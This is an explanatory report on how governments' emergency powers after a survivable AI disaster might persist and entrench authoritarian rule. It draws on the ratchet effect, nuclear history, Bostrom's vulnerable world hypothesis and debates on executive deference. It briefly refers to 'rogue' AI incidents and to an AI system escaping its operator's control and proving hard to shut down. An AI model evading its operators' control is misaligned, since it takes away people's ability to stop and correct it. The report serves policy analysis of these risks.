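# Emergency powers after an AI disaster and the risk of lasting authoritarian rule

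## How a disaster that humanity survives could do permanent harm

Most democratic constitutions allow the government to take extra powers in an emergency, and governments have done so during wars and epidemics and after terrorist attacks. States have begun to prepare for emergencies caused by failures and attacks involving artificial intelligence (AI). *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

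If an AI system caused a great many deaths, or helped someone cause them, and humanity recovered, the response could do more lasting damage than the disaster. A government might acquire powers over AI, data and communications to prevent a repeat, and then keep them. It or a successor might one day use those powers to stay in office for good. Companies are also involved, because they build and run the systems that a government would want to control or use.

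### The terms

A survivable AI disaster is one in which AI does great harm but humanity can recover. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* counts an event as an AI catastrophe if it causes as many deaths or injuries, or as much property damage, as a major natural disaster, which could mean dozens of deaths. An engineered pandemic that killed tens of millions would also qualify, but it would be unlikely to provoke the same response as a disaster that killed dozens.

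Emergency powers are powers that a government may use only in a crisis. They may let it suspend certain rights, set aside some checks and balances and even delay elections, according to *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a guide from International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy. A state of emergency is the formal declaration that brings these powers into force. Constitute, a database of the world's constitutions, groups it with siege and martial law in its entry *Emergency provisions*. A government can also gain lasting powers after a disaster by passing a statute, without declaring an emergency. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) cites the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

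Entrenchment means using power to make oneself harder to remove. It comes in degrees and often fails. Lock-in is a state of affairs so well protected that it lasts for a very long time, perhaps for good. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the idea of lock-in to regimes that might use AI to identify dissenters and so hold on to power.

The last term, existential catastrophe, covers more than extinction. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* recounts that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the notion of existential risk in 2002, included outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, distinguishes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". The dystopia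 makes a survivable disaster relevant here, because people can live through the disaster and still lose their future to what comes after it.

Philosophers disagree about how to define an existential catastrophe, and the definition affects whether a dictatorship counts as one. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to define the term by how things turn out or by the prospects at the time. If the definition depends on how things turn out, nobody could be sure that a dictatorship was an existential catastrophe until it had no chance left of ending. If it depends on the prospects at the time, a dictatorship might count as soon as escape became very unlikely, even if its subjects later escaped.

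### Five steps and their product

For a survivable disaster to do permanent harm through bad government, five things have to happen in order:

1. AI causes a disaster that humanity survives.
2. A government takes new powers in response, for example to inspect data centres, to monitor what people do with AI, or to shut models down.
3. The powers persist after the danger that justified them has passed. The ratchet effect, the claim that government power grows in a crisis and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back, concerns this step.
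4. People in office use the powers for entrenchment, perhaps by watching the opposition or by denying it tools that they keep for themselves.
5. Nobody can undo the entrenchment. Elections, courts, protest, defections within the regime and pressure from abroad all fail, and go on failing.

The last two steps are easy to overlook. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power of any kind does not by itself show that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available ways to correct it do not work.

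Since each step depends on the ones before it, the probability of the whole is a product of conditional probabilities, where the upright bar means "given" and each condition takes the earlier steps as having happened too:

P(permanent harm by this route) = P(disaster) × P(new powers | disaster) × P(persistence | new powers) × P(entrenchment | persistence) × P(irreversibility | entrenchment)

This example assumes that a disaster has already occurred, which removes the first factor, and uses illustrative numbers that are not based on data. With a 50% chance of new powers, 30% that they persist, 20% that someone uses them for entrenchment and 10% that the entrenchment is irreversible, the chance of irreversible entrenchment is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.003, or 0.3%. If AI made entrenched rule much harder to reverse, so that the last factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the chance would be 1.5%. The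 table shows the result of raising each factor to 100% in turn while leaving the others unchanged.

| Step, given a disaster | Illustrative probability | Chance of permanent harm if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| New powers | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| Persistence | 0.3 | 1.0% |
| Entrenchment | 0.2 | 1.5% |
| Irreversibility | 0.1 | 3.0% |

On these numbers, disagreement about whether governments would seize new powers at all can change the answer by at most a factor of two, while disagreement about irreversibility can change it tenfold. The history of past emergencies mostly informs the middle factors. It is much less useful for estimating the last one, because the technology may have changed the odds.

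Two mistakes are easy to make in this arithmetic. One is to use averages across all countries for the factors. Suppose half of all states are sturdy and half are fragile. In the sturdy states, new powers persist 10% of the time, and persistence leads to entrenchment 2% of the time. In the fragile states, the figures are 50% and 38%. The averages are 30% and 20%, as in the example, and multiplying them gives 6%. The true average chance of both persistence and entrenchment is 9.6%, because powers persist mostly in the fragile states, where persistence is also more likely to lead to entrenchment.

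The product, 0.3%, applies to a single government, and the other mistake is to read it as the risk to the whole world. If it held independently for each of fifty governments, the chance that at least one of them ended in irreversible entrenchment would be about 14%. Entrenchment in one country would be terrible for that country but well short of an existential catastrophe. According to *Existential catastrophe*, an entry in an online reference work, a collapse of civilization is an existential catastrophe only if it is both global and irreversible, and it seems right to hold a dystopia to the same test. The final step would then have to include either a regime with worldwide reach or similar regimes nearly everywhere, which should lower most people's estimate of its probability.

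Cremer and Kemp warn that putting numbers on subjective notions of risk can create a false sense of certainty. For that reason, the product is a poor basis for a forecast, though it is useful for finding out where people disagree.

### What the product leaves out

If a government used its emergency powers to imprison its critics for six years and then lost an election, this would add nothing to the total of permanent harm. Its victims would still have suffered. On any ordinary view, temporary repression is a serious harm that a bad response can cause, and it is much more likely than permanent tyranny.

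The product also omits authoritarian rule that becomes entrenched without a disaster. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post that sorts the ways AI could go badly, lists the concentration of power among a few people, and a worldwide shift toward authoritarianism, separately from catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Extreme inequality could concentrate power in this way without anyone declaring an emergency. Fear of a disaster may also be enough for a government to take emergency measures. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI*, a magazine essay from late 2025, imagines a panic in which experts dismiss judicial review and expiry clauses as luxuries because "extinction has no appeals process". If either route is likely, preventing AI disasters, or responding to them well, would remove only part of the danger of lasting authoritarian rule.

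New powers might also prevent a second, worse disaster. The product includes only the harm the powers could do, so even a correct figure of 1.5% is not enough to decide whether a government should take them. That decision also depends on how much the powers would reduce the chance of extinction, and on whether weaker powers would reduce it nearly as much.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as harm. Suppose a government responds by permanently suppressing advanced AI but otherwise rules decently. Cremer and Kemp report that Ord includes a complete renunciation of further technological progress among what he calls "desired dystopias", because it would forfeit most of what humanity could achieve. They themselves regard halting dangerous technologies as a legitimate option that the field has been too quick to rule out. The five steps concern bad government, so they do not settle this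 disagreement.

### Where the idea comes from

Early work on existential risk looked mainly for single events large enough to wipe out humanity. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) argue that this approach misses slower, less direct routes to the same outcome. They borrow a formula from disaster studies, in which risk is the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. In an earthquake, the tremor is the hazard, weak buildings are the vulnerability, and the location of those buildings in an earthquake zone is the exposure. In their terms, a measure that reduces one hazard can leave society more vulnerable to another. In one of their examples, AI surveillance might stop someone from engineering a pandemic, but it might also give a totalitarian regime accurate information for repression.

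Cremer and Kemp come closest to stating the whole argument. They use the term "response risk" for danger created by efforts to reduce danger, and "Stomp Reflex" for governments' habit of using emergency powers to reassert their authority. They argue that greater fear makes strong powers easier to justify, and that no fear is greater than the fear of extinction. Their main precedent is the nuclear age, when the threat of sudden war led the United States to give the president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons and to build up unprecedented official secrecy. This precedent supports the second and third steps well, since those arrangements have lasted for decades, but it gives little support to the fourth and fifth, since presidents with sole launch authority have still lost elections and left office.

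*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive pathway, in which an AI far more capable than humans causes sudden catastrophe, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions wear society down until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh describes a loop in which governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions. In her main illustration, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, economic upheaval and the erosion of rights have already destroyed much of the public's trust when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Blackouts, a financial crash, riots and wars follow. This scenario differs from the five steps, which begin with a disaster and end in a stable regime, because the repression comes before the disaster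 and society then collapses.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of Covid-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence of how fast a shock can travel, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since societies recovered. For decisive risks, she proposes centralized controls similar to those against the spread of nuclear weapons. She would combine these with many separate bodies that watch different sectors for accumulative risks and share what they find. These proposals are in tension, because if the five steps are plausible, the central controls might themselves become one of the accumulating harms.

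Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes the related argument that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these will interact to do much more damage than each would alone, and that the total could amount to an existential catastrophe. The harms interact largely by using up society's ability to respond. He gives the example of Covid-19, which at its peaks left the British health system with little capacity for anything else. One of his routes to catastrophe is extreme concentration of power. In this scenario, a few people, companies or states capture most of the benefits of AI, while surveillance and autonomous armies strengthen autocrats and weakened institutions fail to intervene. In a footnote he adds that AI might first weaken a state, opening the way for an authoritarian coup, after which the state becomes strong again. This is a plausible account of how a disaster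 could lead to entrenched authoritarian rule. Bales claims only that the model deserves attention, and he deliberately concentrates on cases where things go wrong. His paper describes how the later steps could happen but doesn't estimate how often they would.

He also concedes that a dramatic accident might encourage careful regulation and so reduce other harms. Many people who work on AI safety have hoped for a "warning shot" like this that moves governments to act in time. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a forum post, finds it quite plausible that no such event will produce an appropriate response. Online discussions have also raised the possibility that clear evidence of danger could make the governance of AI worse, and that a government powerful enough to suppress AI could itself become the lasting dystopia. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It,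 argues that a disaster people survive would almost necessarily come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence. If so, a government would write its emergency rules in response to a fairly weak system, and it would still have any lasting powers when much stronger systems arrived.

People have taken three positions on these steps. Some think crises leave governments permanently stronger, so an AI disaster would probably give some later ruler the means to abuse power. Others think strong central control would be necessary after such a disaster because the next one might leave no survivors. A third group thinks the danger is overstated, since democracies usually give up emergency powers eventually and would-be autocrats seldom need a disaster to start taking power.

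## The case that crises leave governments permanently stronger

Most people who hold this view draw on *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the American economist and historian Robert Higgs. By the usual measures, the US federal government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900. Higgs argued that it had grown in bursts, especially during the two world wars and the Great Depression, and that after each burst it gave up only part of what it had gained. The economists who have since developed his work are mostly libertarians, who regard this growth as a loss of freedom. The mechanism doesn't depend on that judgement, though, and a supporter of the welfare state could accept it.

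### The five stages of a crisis

Higgs's model runs from normality through expansion, maturity and retrenchment to a new normality, and the Second World War took the United States through all five stages. In normality, government grows at its ordinary pace, within limits that officials and voters take for granted. Expansion begins when people believe there is an emergency and demand that the government act. In the United States, it was under way by September 1940, more than a year before the attack on Pearl Harbor. That month Congress created the country's first peacetime draft, and the same law let the president requisition supplies from companies and take over those that refused. The new powers had reached maturity by 1943. A presidential order that April put nearly all wages and prices under federal control, and officials could seize plants to enforce the rulings of a wartime labour board.

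The US government scaled back its wartime controls after victory in 1945. Mises Wire's *The "Ratchet Effect"* recounts that rationing and blackouts ended and carmakers went back to making passenger cars. But employers kept withholding income tax from wages, and the draft, which Congress let lapse in 1947, returned in 1948 and lasted until 1973. Both were part of the new normal from which the next crisis would start.

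Higgs claims that a crisis leaves government larger than it would otherwise have become, not just larger than it was before. Suppose a government of size 100 is growing by 1% a year when a war takes it to 180, and ten years after the war began it has shrunk to 130. Without the war it would have reached about 110, so the ratchet accounts for 20 of the 30 points of growth. Nobody can observe how large the government would have been without the war, which is a large part of why statistical tests of the ratchet are hard to settle.

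### Scale and scope

*Infectious Diseases and Government Growth* (Goodman, Coyne and Devereaux, 2021) distinguishes the scale of government (the resources it uses) from its scope (what its officials may do). In its example, a police force that gains new powers to watch citizens but keeps the same budget and staff has grown in scope but not in scale.

American figures show how far a government's size and scope can diverge. According to Hall and Yonk (2025), in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, federal employment rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024, more slowly than the population. Over roughly the same period, the Federal Register, in which the government publishes its rules and notices, grew from about 9,500 pages a year to more than 90,000. Page counts are a crude measure of scope, but judged by headcount alone, the federal government would seem to have shrunk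 relative to the country.

Higgs considers scope the more important of the two. "Authority comes first: no authority, then no taxing, spending, or employment," he writes in the book. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, a post for the Independent Institute, he complains that other economists keep testing his idea only against government spending. He also thinks governments in a crisis prefer orders to payments, because orders hide the cost. Conscription, for instance, let the Treasury pay soldiers less than it would have needed to pay volunteers.

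Applying this to AI is an inference, but a law requiring companies to report what customers do with their models, or to install a way to shut those models down, could greatly expand the state's scope while adding very little to its budget.

### Why the powers don't all go back

Goodman and colleagues name several things that keep governments from fully retrenching after a crisis, including legal precedent. A ruling that upholds a crisis measure usually rests on a general principle, which lawyers can then use in cases unrelated to the crisis. The US Supreme Court upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination in 1905, and in 1927 it relied on that decision to uphold the forced sterilization of people the state considered mentally unfit.

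New agencies are another reason crises leave governments stronger. The staff of these agencies want to keep their jobs and to have larger budgets and more discretion, so they look for reasons to carry on. Even an agency that a government abolishes can become a template for a later one. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender of the 1930s, followed the model of a First World War body, and in 1940 Congress gave it new powers to finance war production. The labour board of 1942 was also copied from one in the previous war.

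Some people outside government profit from the new arrangements and lobby for them. Higgs reports that a hundred firms received two-thirds of American military business in the Second World War, and that defence contractors afterwards became a powerful lobby. Beneficiaries can also emerge later. American cities adopted zoning partly because reformers blamed crowded housing for epidemics of cholera and tuberculosis. That reasoning eventually lost influence, but the zoning laws stayed. Goodman and colleagues report that the laws later became stricter, partly because homeowners, whose houses gain value when building is restricted, had become better at influencing government.

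Changed beliefs matter most in Higgs's account. A measure that seemed outrageous before a crisis seems normal to people who have lived under it. The effect can be strongest among officials. Higgs cites a biography of Henry Stimson, secretary of war during World War II, which says that wartime service gave a generation of educated Americans "a taste for power" and contacts they kept for decades. Many of them went on to run American foreign policy in the Cold War.

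Beliefs also determine whether the ratchet starts. In the depression of 1893 to 1896, when unemployment reached 18%, President Grover Cleveland successfully resisted demands for federal relief because he thought the Constitution left such matters to local government and charity. Higgs therefore claims only that crises enlarge government where the public and its leaders already accept an active state, as they have in most rich countries for about a century. This qualification makes the theory more believable but also harder to refute, because its defenders can respond to a crisis that didn't enlarge government by saying that people lacked the necessary beliefs.

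Most of Higgs's examples concern taxes, subsidies and regulation, and a country can have a lot of all three and still vote its leaders out. Goodman and colleagues describe a case closer to authoritarian rule. When plague reached Cape Town in 1901, officials used a public health law from a smallpox epidemic in the 1880s to force between six and seven thousand Africans out of their homes and onto a sewage farm outside the city. The medical officer of health and other colonial officials then campaigned to make segregation permanent. Goodman and colleagues consider this a foundation of apartheid. The officials were racists before the plague arrived and might well have segregated the city without it. But the plague gave them a legal means and a respectable reason to do so, and the segregation outlasted the epidemic.

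### Nuclear technology

Nuclear physics, like AI, began as the work of scientists in universities and companies, and it turned out to have civilian uses and the capacity to kill enormous numbers of people. In *The Nuclear Ratchet*, Coyne and Hall (2025) use Higgs's model to explain how the United States acquired nuclear weapons, built a huge stockpile and later cut it. They add the idea of "compounded" crises, in which several real or perceived emergencies build on one another.

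The first of these crises was the threat from Nazi Germany. Fear of a German bomb led the US government to start the Manhattan Project, which put laboratories, factories and parts of universities under army control. The fear was at least partly mistaken. Popp, de Klerk and Reed conclude in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* that a uranium bomb was technically and economically out of Germany's reach. American officials could not have known this when they took these powers.

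After the war the government dismantled most of its economic controls, but it kept control of the atomic bomb project and put that control into law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the project from the army to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, which took ownership of the country's fissile material and the plants that produced it. The act also made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless the commission chose to release it. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb, years before most Americans expected it to. President Truman responded by making the hydrogen bomb a priority, as the American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* (2026) describes. The agency, laboratories and secrecy law for this work were already in place because of the previous crisis.

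The American stockpile did shrink, from more than 31,000 warheads in the 1960s to fewer than 4,000 today, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Coyne and Hall attribute much of this restraint to ideology, the same factor that held back Cleveland. Their work is about arsenals, so applying it to the law of nuclear technology is an inference, but the distinction between scale and scope makes it a natural one. The number of warheads, a measure of scale, fell by almost nine-tenths, but the scope of government control shrank much less. Congress allowed private reactors in 1954 and private ownership of nuclear fuel in 1964, both under federal licence, and the secrecy rules for weapons remain in force.

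The nuclear case is imperfect evidence for the ratchet because the danger never went away. The Soviet arsenal was real, and other countries have since built their own. A government that keeps strict control of plutonium for eighty years may be responding to a risk that has lasted just as long. The case does show that a democracy can take a whole field of technology under state control in an emergency and still hold it several generations later. If dangerous AI is also a lasting problem, it will be similarly difficult to tell a ratchet from a sensible precaution.

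### Emergency powers before the emergency

Higgs's sequence starts with a crisis, but Kevin Frazier thinks it could start sooner. Frazier helps lead a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas and is a fellow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (October 2026), he argues that growing concern about catastrophic AI risks threatens to make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has happened.

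If he is right, the ratchet could be harder to reverse than in the wartime cases. This is an inference from Higgs's model, in which governments start to scale back their powers when the threat recedes. Officials who took powers against a disaster that had not yet happened would have no such moment, and they could treat every quiet year as proof that the powers were working. The Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* makes a similar argument in stronger language, warning of "permanent emergency governance" over computing, research and information. It argues that private firms learn from lawsuits and competition when they have gone wrong, whereas states that act to prevent catastrophes get much weaker feedback.

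Officials face widespread public fear of AI. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll taken after a series of "rogue" AI incidents in the summer of 2026. Six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. Lawmakers have proposed "kill switches" for AI, but Klaassen and Frazier object that nobody has made clear who would use them, what they would shut off or when this would be justified. On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor and demanded a pause on advanced systems, according to Raw Story's *Alarms blare as 'unprecedented threat' facing US roils lawmaker* (2026).

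Sanders's speech supports Frazier less than it appears to. Sanders has also introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development, and a law passed through ordinary congressional debate is not an emergency power. Planning for an emergency is also different from declaring one. Frazier himself, in *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (2024), examined how state governments could continue after an AI disaster and asked what powers their legislatures might need, and for how long.

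The state of American emergency law strengthens his worry. Law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin write in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026) that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks that the executive can invoke at will". Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, recalls Justice Robert Jackson's warning that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies", which he wrote in 1952 when the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. A president who can act alone by declaring an emergency has a reason to find one, and widespread fear of AI would make the declaration easier to defend.

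### What an AI disaster would add

An actual AI disaster would create the usual pressures, and several of its likely features would strengthen them. Writers on AI have documented some of these features. The claim that each feature would strengthen the ratchet is this report's inference, except where it is credited to a named author.

It would be hard to tell when an emergency declared after an AI disaster was over, because there would be no surrender, as in a war, or falling case count, as in an epidemic. Copies of the model responsible might survive on unchecked computers, and more capable models would keep arriving, so an official could say in good faith every year that the danger had grown. American law already allows emergencies to continue indefinitely. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, counts 54 active national emergencies, up from 30 in 2013, and some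 have lasted for decades.

Rivalry between states could prolong the emergency further. Hall and Yonk describe a study of relations between the United States and China in which each government's expansion is a crisis for the other, leaving both with less opportunity to scale back. The study concerns foreign policy in general, but if China answered an AI disaster by taking direct control of its leading developers, American officials could easily see this as a new danger and do something similar.

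The threat would also come from software running on ordinary computers. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) finds that US authorities could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. Officials might not know where it was running, and backup generators could keep a data centre going after the grid connection was cut. After a disaster, a government would have good reason to fix this by requiring a register of large computing sites, rights of inspection and perhaps remote shutdown. Data centres serve hospitals, banks and newspapers, so these powers would reach much further into everyday life than similar powers over uranium enrichment plants, which are few and which most people never deal with.

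Much of the response would probably be secret, since details of how an AI system caused mass deaths could help someone repeat the attack. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, argues that governments will treat frontier AI as a matter of national security whatever anyone says. He warns that trusting them blindly would lead towards "dangerous and self-entrenching power concentration", with the technology in the hands of intelligence agencies or political appointees. He accepts that the security risks are real and wants solutions that distribute some of the power. Secrecy would especially help the agencies, because only officials whose budgets depended on the answer could judge whether the danger had passed. A court would find it hard to overrule them on evidence it could not see.

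Finally, tools built for the emergency would have other uses. A system for monitoring what people do with AI would keep its value long after the danger had passed, unlike ration books, which lose their purpose once food is plentiful. Police could use it against ordinary crime, and tax and immigration officials would soon want access, so agencies that had never worked on AI safety would also lobby to keep it. Believers in the ratchet say this happened with surveillance after 2001, which Econlib, an economics website, cites as a more recent example of Higgs's effect. A government could build such a system in good faith to prevent a second disaster, and a later government could use it to watch the opposition, perhaps without a new law.

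## The case for strong central control after an AI disaster

People who favour strong central control can accept that emergency powers tend to persist and still want governments to take them after an AI disaster. They worry about a second disaster, because the knowledge and hardware behind the first would still exist and AI systems would keep getting more capable. A second disaster might kill everyone, which they consider worse than a loss of liberty. Only a public authority can force its way into a data centre, ban a line of research or bargain with a foreign government. If these powers were the only thing preventing human extinction, it would be reckless for a government to give them up on schedule.

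### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom makes the most general form of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

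Nuclear weapons were what Bostrom calls a grey ball, a technology that does harm but does not destroy civilization by default, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery were enough to make one. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, since others would have rediscovered it, and no government could have confiscated all the glass and batteries. If even one person in a million was willing to blow up a city, out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity, a country of 300 million would contain 300 such people.

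Bostrom hypothesizes that at some level of technology the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that someone would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

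Besides the danger from individuals with easily made nuclear bombs, Bostrom describes dangers from powerful states that would gain by striking first, from huge numbers of people who each do a little damage, and from experiments that go wrong through bad luck. He finds the gentler remedies too weak. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, although slowing a few dangerous technologies can buy time. Changing people's motives would have to work on almost everyone. He guesses that halving the number of potential mass murderers would cut the risk from individuals by only 5% or 10%, because the number of willing users needed to devastate civilization with a new weapon could be anywhere from one to hundreds.

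That leaves preventive policing and global governance. The police would need to intercept anyone who began to prepare an act of mass destruction. In Bostrom's extreme illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. Global governance would have to stop states from using weapons of mass destruction themselves and compel reluctant states to police their own people, because a single country that refused could be the source of a pandemic that killed billions.

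Bostrom argues that waiting for clear evidence of danger may leave too little time to respond, because a surveillance system takes years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. A government could instead build the system early and leave it mostly unused. He concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key. Better social control could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, it might be "game over for political progress", since the regime might never let anyone try an alternative.

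He suggests reducing these dangers with designs that require several independent parties to consent before the system will operate. He also thinks a careful project begun in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism by forestalling a cruder one begun in a crisis. This is a good reason to prepare, but it counts against building such a system right after an AI disaster, when the builders would be frightened and in a hurry.

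How much policing an AI disaster would justify depends on what caused it. If a lone attacker used a freely available model to design a pathogen, the case would resemble the easy bombs scenario, and partial measures might fail. If a system escaped from one of the few companies able to train frontier models, governments could monitor only those companies. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an early version of the argument, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

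Bostrom says that his argument supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority abhors, and he does not judge whether surveillance would be desirable overall. In practice, it would be hard to build that ability without also making it possible to suppress other acts, because cameras that could catch someone assembling a weapon could also catch someone printing leaflets.

### Deference to the executive

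Bostrom says little about which branch of a national government should hold these powers. In *Terror in the Balance*, the American law professors Posner and Vermeule (2007) argue that the executive should hold them. They were writing about the response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, not AI.

Posner and Vermeule start from a trade-off between security and liberty. Some policies are so poor that a government can improve both at once. If an AI company stores its most dangerous model where thieves can copy it, better locks make people safer and restrict hardly anyone's freedom. A government that has used up such improvements has reached what they call the security-liberty frontier, where more of one means less of the other. Critics point out that many real policies fall short of the frontier. Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, replies that this is consistent with the thesis. He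 is right, but his reply limits what the thesis can justify. Before giving up a liberty, citizens would want to know whether the government could still improve security with less loss of freedom, and they can't learn that from the existence of a frontier.

The argument for deferring to the executive is that it can act faster than a legislature or a court, keeps secrets better, and employs people with experience of security threats. Posner and Vermeule, in book excerpts reproduced in the law blog Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), want judges to uphold an emergency measure if it has any rational basis, so that they "should almost always defer". They argue that judges have less information than officials and can panic like anyone else, and that fear sometimes improves decisions by overcoming inertia. In *Emergencies and Democratic Failure* (2005), they had already denied that democracies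 are more likely to mistreat minorities in an emergency than at other times. They also deny that the ratchet exists.

These arguments would be strong in the first days after an AI disaster. Officials might have hours to find a runaway system, much of the evidence would be secret, and few judges would understand it. But a president who decides when the emergency is over could prolong it indefinitely. In *Online Symposium*, Posner and Vermeule (2007) write that the emergency, in the broad sense, "never ends", because technology has left the public more exposed to devastating attacks. They predicted that a Democratic president would not cut back the surveillance and detention powers of the Bush years.

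Like believers in the ratchet, they expected the powers to last, but they regarded this as a sensible adjustment to a lasting danger. In their view, a mixture of elections, political competition and limited public scrutiny of the government protects citizens. Entrenchment weakens all three, so their argument offers little reassurance once somebody in power is trying to become irremovable.

*Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11* (Posner, 2013) describes voters as a further safeguard. A president can hide how he fights terrorists but not whether they go on killing civilians, so voters can judge him by results. This safeguard would work badly for rare disasters. Suppose controls cut the chance of an AI catastrophe in a given decade from 5% to 2%. A decade would then pass without a catastrophe 98% of the time with controls and 95% of the time without them, so voters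 would learn almost nothing from ten quiet years about whether the controls helped.

Posner's article is mainly a reply to the law professor Stephen Holmes, who thinks emergencies call for stricter rules because people under pressure make basic mistakes. Holmes recalls two nurses preparing to give his injured daughter a blood transfusion. One read the blood type from the bag and the other read it from her chart, then they swapped and repeated the check. This took precious time, but it prevented a common and deadly error. Posner answers that rules suit recurring situations, such as transfusions, but the emergencies that call for deference are new, so a rule written beforehand would often be wrong.

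A first AI disaster would be new, which supports Posner's view, but some parts of the response are predictable. For example, whoever issued a shutdown order would need to be sure that it named the right system, because a mistake could cut off a hospital. A second official could check this in minutes. Holmes seems right about such checks, though Posner seems right about the larger choice of strategy.

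Deference also assumes that the executive is competent. Huq (2007) objected in *Foolish Deference*, a review of the book, that the White House's claims to competence clashed with mounting evidence of negligence and malfeasance. AI adds a further problem, because much of the expertise is inside companies.

### Using an emergency to change society

Most law on emergency powers is based on the idea that governments should use them only to restore the conditions that existed before the emergency. After an AI disaster, that might be the wrong aim, because those conditions had produced the disaster. Chachko and Linos (2024), in *Emergency Powers for Good*, use examples from economics, migration and energy to argue that emergency measures may sometimes change society permanently. A permanent licensing system for frontier models, imposed under emergency powers, would be a similar measure.

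The usual legal test requires an emergency measure to be necessary and proportional to the crisis. Chachko and Linos think this has become a fiction, because governments routinely defend sweeping reforms as proportional responses. They propose that courts uphold a transformative measure if it meets four conditions:

- It follows a severe crisis.
- The procedure is transparent and the measure has a time limit.
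- It has broad political consensus behind it.
- It does not discriminate, even indirectly, against vulnerable groups.

The test applies only to stable democracies with strong courts, and it excludes anything that would end free and fair elections. President Trump's border wall fails because Congress voted against it twice, and President Biden's plan to forgive student debt fails because it had no support from the other party. President George W. Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes, as does Next Generation EU, the European Union's pandemic stimulus programme, which nearly doubled the EU's budget.

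Posner had seen the same opportunity in emergencies. *Emergencies and political change* emphasizes the good that can come from political upheaval and says that emergencies have often freed regimes from stagnation. But the proposal alarmed Schmidt and Kimbrell, who campaign against the abuse of emergency powers at the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian-leaning group. In *Unlawful Actions for Good*, they call it an argument for the benevolent dictator. They argue that a crisis produces only the appearance of consensus. People rally round the president, critics keep quiet for fear of seeming disloyal, and the measure remains after the mood has passed. They also dispute the example of the car industry. The Senate had voted down a rescue, the money Bush used was meant for financial institutions, and many in his own party objected. If that counts as consensus, they say, people can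 use the standard to justify whatever they prefer.

Chachko and Linos answer in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security* that a measure must meet both new conditions. If fear creates a false consensus, the rule against discrimination still acts as a check, and time limits keep that consensus from becoming entrenched. They add that courts would apply the test in countries where the ordinary constitutional limits still held.

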